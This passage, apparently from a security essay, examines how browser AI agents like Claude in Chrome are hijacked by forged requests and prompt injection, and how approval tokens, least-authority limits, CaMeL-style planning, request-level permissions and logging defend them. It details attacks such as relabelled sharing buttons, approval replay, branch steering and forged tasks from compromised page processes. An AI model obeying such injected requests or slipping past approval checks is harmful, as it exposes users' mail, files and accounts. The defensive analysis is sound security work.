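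t = MAC_K(hash(action, arguments, account, session), nonce, expiry)

Here the action is "share", and the arguments are F, P and whether P may edit the file. The account is the user's work account, and the session is the current task. The nonce is a random number that the extension uses for this approval only, and the expiry is the time when the approval lapses. The process has five steps:

1. The model requests the action, and the background process records its details in a fixed format.
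2. Ordinary code builds the approval request from that record, and the side panel displays it.
3. The user clicks "Allow". The background process checks that the answer came from the panel and issues t.
4. Just before the action runs, the background process computes the hash again from what is about to happen and checks that t matches. It also checks the expiry and makes sure that the nonce is unused.
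5. It marks the nonce as used and then runs the action.

The fixed format prevents two different actions from producing the same hash. If the software just joined the fields, "ab" followed by "c" would look the same as "a" followed by "bc". The order of the last step also matters. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design in which the software uses up the approval before the action runs, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed.

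Chrome stops the background process when it is idle, so the extension must either keep K and the used nonces in its own storage or create a new K at each start, which would cancel any outstanding approvals.

The same process issues and checks t, so it could get much the same protection without a MAC by checking each action against a private list of approved ones. A MAC becomes useful when the token has to pass through something less trusted, such as a content script or a remote server. It still cannot prove the user's approval to Google or a bank, because anyone who holds K can create a valid token. The passkey signature in Secure Payment Confirmation does not have that limit.

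The panel must show the same details that the token covers. Kodathala and colleagues tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a server ask the user a question, and found that the server could put any text in the question. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user answered. They also tested the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published for purchases by AI agents. The protocol tied approval to the merchant's identifier, but its sample dialogue showed a name the merchant had chosen, so two merchants could look alike. For a shared file, the panel should therefore show P's full email address and enough information to tell F from another file with the same name.

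### Five attacks on the scheme

**Forged start click.** Manifold's script can still open the panel and load the Gmail task, because the token controls what Claude does rather than how the task starts. But Claude needs a token before it reads any mail, and the script cannot click "Allow" in the panel, so the attack fails unless the user approves. In the "Automatically approve" setting, the classifier would probably allow the task, so the start button still needs its own protection.

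Under this scheme, the repeated messages of agreement that LayerX's script sends have no effect, because the background process requires a token and issues one only after a click in the panel.

**Replay.** An attacker who copies t cannot use it to share F again, because the nonce has already been used, and cannot use it to share another file, because the hash would differ. The list of used nonces must be kept outside any saved state that the agent can restore. Kodathala and colleagues found that in five of the agent toolkits they tested, an approval worked again after they restored the agent to an earlier state.

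The token scheme fails if autonomous mode skips the token check, because an attacker who could set skipPermissions would not need to forge a token. The extension should require a token for actions such as sharing and sending in every mode, and a separate token for switching to autonomous mode. Users would then see some approval requests even in autonomous mode, which partly defeats its purpose.

Suppose Claude is about to click the Google Drive sharing button that LayerX renamed "Request feedback". The extension records the action as "click" and the argument as the button with that label. The user sees a request to let Claude click "Request feedback" and approves it. The hash matches, the nonce is new and the token has not expired, so Claude clicks and Google Drive shares F with P. All the checks pass because the user approved only the click, not its effect. If the extension instead records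 the action as "share F with P", the panel shows that, and the user has a reason to refuse.

### Working out what a click will do

The extension can identify which button the agent is about to click, but not necessarily what the website will do in response. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a research browser that tries to determine this. Before a click that would submit a form, trusted code reads where the form sends its data, the recipient, the amount and any hidden fields. The browser then displays these details in its own interface, where the page cannot alter them.

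One test closely resembles LayerX's attack. The user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary approval dialogue takes its text from the label, so the user sees a request to save a draft. The research browser's card shows a transfer, its recipient and its amount.

Irshad and colleagues ran 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on several language models, 293 trials in all.

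| What the user saw | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval request | 78% | 80% |
| A request based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| A card based on the form's contents | 0% | 78% |

The zero comes from a test with a simulated user who refused every request that the card marked as high-risk. It shows that the card exposed the attacks in this test, but not that real users would have stopped them all. The gap between no request and a request based on the label was small, which suggests that a dialogue that repeats the page's own words offers almost no protection against these attacks.

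The browser also has to check the action after the click. In another test, the page showed the correct recipient while the user decided, then replaced it with the attacker's account on submission. The research browser compared the outgoing request with what the user had approved and stopped the payment. Irshad and colleagues list the recipient and amount among the details the browser compares, but not an uploaded file, so a page might be able to swap the file after approval. Checking a hash of all the arguments would detect the swap.

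The effect of a click is harder to predict in many web applications than on these test pages. The research browser's published rules mainly cover clicks that submit a form, so it might not ask for approval before the agent clicks a sharing button that works through the site's own scripts. When the agent's software cannot determine what a click will do, the safest option is to let the user make that click.

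A connector can avoid much of this difficulty. If Claude shares a file through the Google Drive API instead of clicking on the page, its request must specify the file and the recipient. The extension can show the user those details and bind the approval to them, so a relabelled button on the page no longer matters.

### What an exact approval still misses

Even an exact record of a request may not describe everything the request does. In one scenario from *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a Claude Code user approved a command that saves a set of changes to a project. A script in the project ran automatically before each save and added another edited file to the set. Claude ran exactly the approved command, but in 9 of 20 runs it also saved a change that the approval did not cover.

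Wang then tested a token much like t that also covered the agent's identity, because one agent can pass work to another. When he replayed 118 recorded runs, the token blocked every case in which a different agent or a later session used an old approval. It made no significant difference in the scenario with the extra file, because the command was the same before and after approval. The study is a working draft and covers one product, but this limit follows from the design, because a token can protect only the details that the software puts into it.

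Correctly approved actions can also add up to something the user forbade, as with the invoices sent to an auditor. Hossain and colleagues address this by tracking where the data came from and checking the combined effect before each action runs. This takes considerably more work than checking one request, because their software has to follow a file through every step.

Binding approval to one action does not make users more careful. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who sent many approval requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a modelled human user, even with the full defence in place. Limiting pending requests and asking less often both help. Their design lets a user approve a group of similar actions, but every detail must stay the same unless the user has explicitly allowed it to vary within a limit. For example, a user could let an agent send up to five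 emails to one colleague without letting it email anyone else.

A clear display also seems to help automated reviewers. The researchers showed 15 language models a request to email a report to the user's boss, in which the agent had secretly added another recipient. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card built from the actual request. Across a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the researchers attribute most of those refusals to placeholder text in the test.

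### Few products bind approvals this way

Microsoft has published the closest design from a large company. Its Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling AI agents, includes a procedure in which each approval covers the whole action and works only once. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives 13 September 2026 as the date Microsoft accepted the design. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the software blocked an action that had changed after approval. It did not limit the number of pending requests, leaving that to the developer.

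Toolkits for building agents are less consistent. The researchers could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three resisted attempts to change the action after approval, one resisted some of them, and four let the changed action run. A developer who uses one of those four may overestimate how much the user's approval protects.

As of late 2026, no released browser agent appears to have adopted a full scheme of this kind. Irshad and colleagues built a working browser, but it is a research system. Claude in Chrome has part of such a scheme. Users give one-time approvals in the side panel, and the extension deletes them after use. Anthropic has not said whether the extension compares the action with the approved details just before it runs, or whether the approval covers the click itself or its effect.

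## Limiting what a wrongly triggered agent can do

Better checks on callers and approvals would stop many forged requests, but researchers keep finding new ways to forge them. It is safer to assume that one will eventually get through and to limit what the agent can reach when it does. Security engineers call this least authority, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The compiler in Hardy's story could overwrite the billing file because its licence covered a whole directory, when it needed to write only one file there.

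### One inbox request under five limits

Suppose a user's browser is logged in to mail, a calendar, file storage and a bank. A script then sends the agent a forged request to read the inbox and forward what it finds to a stranger. Each row of the table adds one limit to those in the rows above.

| Limit added | What an attacker can still reach | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All four accounts | Nothing |
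| The bank is on a list of blocked sites | Mail, calendar and files | Help with banking |
| The agent runs in a separate profile, logged in only to mail and calendar | Mail and calendar | Tasks that need files |
| The agent may use only the mail site for this task | Mail | Tasks that combine mail with another site |
| The agent may read mail but not send or delete it | The contents of the mailbox | Replies and tidying up |
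| The agent may read only today's messages | One day's mail | Questions about older messages |

The user or an administrator sets the first two limits in advance, so they apply regardless of what a request contains. Anthropic now offers a version of the separate profile, a browser built into Claude's desktop app that, according to Anthropic, does not have the user's logins unless the user imports them. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) advises companies to keep email out of agent profiles. That would block the forged inbox request, but the user could no longer ask the agent for an inbox summary either.

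Whether the other three limits work depends on who sets them. If the software works them out from the request, an attacker who writes the request also chooses the limits. For stored tasks like the nine in Claude in Chrome, a developer can avoid this by fixing each task's access in the extension's code. The calendar task, for example, could be allowed only to read the calendar.

Even one day's mail can be valuable to an attacker because it may contain login codes for other accounts. Zenity exploited such codes in its PleaseFix attacks. Even if the send button is blocked, an agent that can open any web address can leak a message by putting its text in the address, as in the attacks that used crafted links.

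### Enforcing limits on web requests

These limits are hard to enforce on clicks, because the same click can open a message or delete one depending on the page. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) first tried to stop an agent from navigating to a particular site, but the agent searched for the site and clicked the result. They then built a system that checks the web requests the browser sends after each click.

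In ceLLMate, a website's developers publish a list that matches requests to actions. A shop's list would distinguish the request that displays the basket from the one that places an order. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write permissions for these actions. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the fewest permissions that should be enough for it, and the user confirms them. A Chrome extension then blocks any request they don't allow.

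Permissions can include conditions. If a user allows one purchase of up to $50, the software has to count purchases as well as check the amount. Otherwise, an agent could buy two baskets at $49 each.

The system blocked the attacks in WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for web agents, and made tasks take 7.25% to 15% longer. Language models selected the right permissions more than 94% of the time. But each website needs its own list, and where a list is missing or incomplete the user gets no new protection. Meng and colleagues wrote a 51-entry list by hand for part of GitLab. The system also doesn't track where data came from, so an agent with permission to read private mail and post public comments could copy the mail into a comment.

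Meng and colleagues assume that no malicious extension interferes with web requests, and say that a user with malicious extensions "has bigger problems". This assumption is a significant limitation here because many of the forged requests came from extensions. However, an extension confined to claude.ai could not alter requests to Gmail, so ceLLMate's blocking might still work against it. A browser maker could remove the need for the assumption by building the checks into the browser.

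### Chrome's origin sets and checking model

Google has designed related limits for the Gemini agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that chooses two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may also click and type on pages from the second. Chrome withholds content from other origins, including unrelated ads embedded in a page, from the model. The component that chooses the sets receives no web content, so text planted in a page cannot directly make it add a site.

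For an inbox summary, this would keep the agent away from the bank but protect the mail less. The agent usually has to click a message to open it, so it would probably need permission to click on the mail site, and that permission would also cover the send button. A limit on requests can be more precise, because opening a message and sending one produce different requests. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type, so the separate limit on reading was not yet in place.

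A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and rejects those that do not serve the user's stated goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. When the agent's model writes a web address, ordinary code allows only known public addresses, which makes it harder to send private data out in an address.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. Before sending a message or paying for something, the agent "will try to pause" and ask the user to approve or complete the step. That wording is a weaker commitment than the rule for banking and medical sites, which ordinary code checks against a list.

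Google tests these defences with automatically generated attack sites and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break them. But Parker publishes no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the design adds or how often it blocks legitimate work.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google's critic draws partly on CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. In an ordinary agent, one model both reads emails and decides what to do next. CaMeL gives these jobs to separate models.

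If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, a planning model that has received only that request writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and displays the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. An email telling the agent to forward the inbox therefore reaches only a model that cannot forward anything, and at worst the user gets a misleading summary.

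An attacker can still tamper with the data the program uses. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a file to the address in Anna's last email, planted text might cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy each time the program calls a tool.

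CaMeL makes the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its task completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested its security by adapting AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

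Browser tasks are harder to plan in advance because the planning model has to prepare for pages it will never be shown. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo, and the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine much of a model's cost.

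Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. For this figure, they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. A browser agent's user would notice that loss, since someone has to recognise failed attempts and rerun them.

The fixed plan also allows an attack the researchers call branch steering. Many plans include a step to close any cookie notice, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one and get the agent to click it. The agent follows its plan but ends up on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks got past both defences.

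These results need independent confirmation. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's authors, also worked on both of these follow-up studies and on ceLLMate.

### When the attacker writes the request

Most of these designs protect a genuine request from text that the agent reads later. A forged request arrives before the agent makes its plan, so the defences may treat it as the user's own.

| Defence | Planted text in an email | A forged request |
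| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome's critic | Can reject actions that do not serve the user's goal | Uses the attacker's goal as its standard |
| Chrome's origin sets | Keep the agent away from unrelated sites | May include any site the forged task appears to need |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Prevents the text from adding steps | Turns the attacker's request into the plan |
| ceLLMate's permissions | Block actions outside the task | Fit the attacker's task, but the user must first confirm them |
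| Blocked sites and separate profiles | Keep some accounts out of reach | Give the same protection |

Tallam and Miller identify CaMeL's trust in the initial prompt as a gap. They propose screening prompts for suspicious links and phrases, which would take less than 5 milliseconds. This might stop a crude attack, but a forged request to summarise the inbox contains nothing suspicious.

Their other proposal is more useful because it bases approval on the action rather than on who requested it. The agent could read public or openly shared data without asking, but might need a quick confirmation to move a file and stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. It is unclear where reading private mail would fit, since it changes nothing but can still cause serious harm.

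Peters-Gill and colleagues show how an agent can mistake untrusted text for its user's instructions. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent retrieved the records, which contained planted instructions, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent that sent messages. The CaMeL defense protected each agent separately, but the third agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels reduced the success rate of such attacks in their tests from 0.2% to zero.

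Some of CaMeL's data policies could also help against a forged request. For example, a rule against sending private files outside the company applies no matter who makes the request. The company has to maintain the list of permitted recipients itself, because if the list came from the prompt, an attacker could add a name to it.

None of the checks on a model's plan would have stopped GlicJack, which bypassed the model.

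### Forged messages inside nine products

Chrome normally runs each website in a separate process, a confined part of the browser with its own memory. This protection, called site isolation, prevents an attacker who takes over one page's process from reading other sites. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and colleagues tested whether browser agents weaken it.

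The researchers examined two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions. These products generally keep the agent's controls in a protected process, which exchanges internal messages with the processes that display web pages. The researchers assumed that the agent had opened a malicious page and that the page had exploited a memory bug to take over the process displaying it. They tested whether that process could send messages that appeared to come from the user.

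This is a demanding assumption. The researchers met it by using known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. An attacker targeting an up-to-date browser would need a bug that the user's version had not yet fixed. By the researchers' count, from 2023 to 2025 Chrome had an average of at least one flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in a page's process.

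Eight of the nine products accepted forged tasks and could be made to read web content for the attacker. Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS could also be made to open pages, click and type on other sites. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get out of the page's process, but here the agent crossed that boundary for the attacker.

In one demonstration, BrowserOS retrieved the abstract of a submitted paper from a test copy of a conference website where the victim was logged in. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account, using earlier conversations with the agent to make the message convincing.

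WebPilot resisted the forged tasks because it could only read and summarise certain pages. This shows the value of least authority, though such tight limits make an agent considerably less useful. These limits did not protect WebPilot's stored data. The researchers could extract private information from all nine products, including conversation histories from five and API keys from seven. An API key lets its holder use an AI service through the victim's account.

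To block forged tasks, the agent can check the sender of each internal message and accept tasks only from its own panel. Chrome records the sender outside the page's process, where the attacker cannot change the record. Unlike an origin check for claude.ai, this check works well because the panel and the web page have different origins. The researchers also recommend keeping private data in storage that web pages' processes cannot read.

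When the paper was written, only BrowserOS had addressed the reported flaws, and the researchers were waiting for the other vendors to respond. BrowserOS had also moved its agent to a server on the user's computer, which created a similar weakness because a malicious page could send that server a forged task without exploiting a memory bug.

Lee and colleagues also tested a defence similar to Chrome's critic against planted text and, unlike Google, published results. They kept web content away from the planning model and had another model check each action against the user's request. The table gives the results for 100 tasks.

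| Product | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserOS | 89% and 0% | 20% and 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% and 0% | 27% and 29% |

The researchers call the loss in BrowserOS modest, but it is six of the original 20 tasks, or nearly a third. A difference this small could still partly be chance. The attacks tried only to make the agent open one web address, and the researchers do not report any designed to fool the new checking model. The defence also treats the user's request as trusted, so it would not replace the sender check.

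### What administrators can control

Owners of a company's Team or Enterprise account decide whether employees can use the extension and which sites it can access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. They can list either the sites Claude may use or the sites it may not, as Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* explains. A list of permitted sites is safer because nobody has to predict every site that could cause harm, but employees have to ask for each new one.

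These settings are worth checking even if administrators never chose to introduce the agent. According to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, the extension is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the company has already disabled it. For organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, it stays off until an owner turns it on. The same site lists apply to Claude's built-in browser.

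Administrators can reduce the chance of a forged request by using Chrome's management policies to allow only approved extensions. This blocks most fake AI assistants like those in the AiFrame campaign. It does not help if an attacker later buys an approved extension, and employees must wait for a review before installing useful tools.

Administrators can also stop extensions from running on particular sites. If they did this for claude.ai and exempted Claude's own extension, the rogue extensions behind ClaudeBleed, the forged click and ThisBash could not run their scripts there. This control is well targeted because most extensions have no reason to run on an assistant's website. The company would need to exempt those that do, including password managers and accessibility tools. The control would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, which did not need a rogue extension.

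If a product lets administrators disable autonomous mode, doing so restores the approval box that stopped Manifold's forged click in ask mode. The company can then no longer run tasks unattended, and its employees get more prompts, which they may gradually stop reading. It may be better to disable autonomous mode only for employees whose accounts could be used to do the most damage.

### What network monitoring misses

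Many companies inspect traffic between their computers and the internet, but a hijacked agent's traffic looks much like the user's. The agent works in the user's browser and existing sessions, so there is no unusual login to detect. If it forwards a private message through Gmail, the company sees only an encrypted connection to Google, as it would if the user had sent the message. Even companies that decrypt this traffic cannot tell from the request whether a person or an agent clicked the button.

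Borah notes that a malicious email may look harmless to a security filter because its instructions are aimed at the agent rather than the reader. Monitoring can still catch an agent that sends data to an unfamiliar server.

Borah recommends recording every prompt, every tool call and the data each call returns. He works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits from this advice. But the agent's software does have information that the network lacks. These records may still not reveal a forged click like Manifold's, because it would look like a normal task.

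The log therefore also needs to record whether each task began with text typed in the side panel, a website button, a message, a link or a schedule. For a click, it should keep the isTrusted value, and for a message, the sender's address. It should also record the permission mode and any change to it. An investigator could then spot a scripted click, or notice that an onboarding task had started months after the user finished onboarding. The investigator still could not tell from the log which extension was responsible if its script ran as part of the claude.ai page.

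Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. When an agent summarizes an inbox, a full log of the task contains the user's mail, so anyone who can read the log can read the messages. A company can reduce this risk by logging the start of each task, the sites visited and the actions taken, but not page contents. Investigators would then know that an agent had opened the mailbox, but might not be able to tell which private details it had read.
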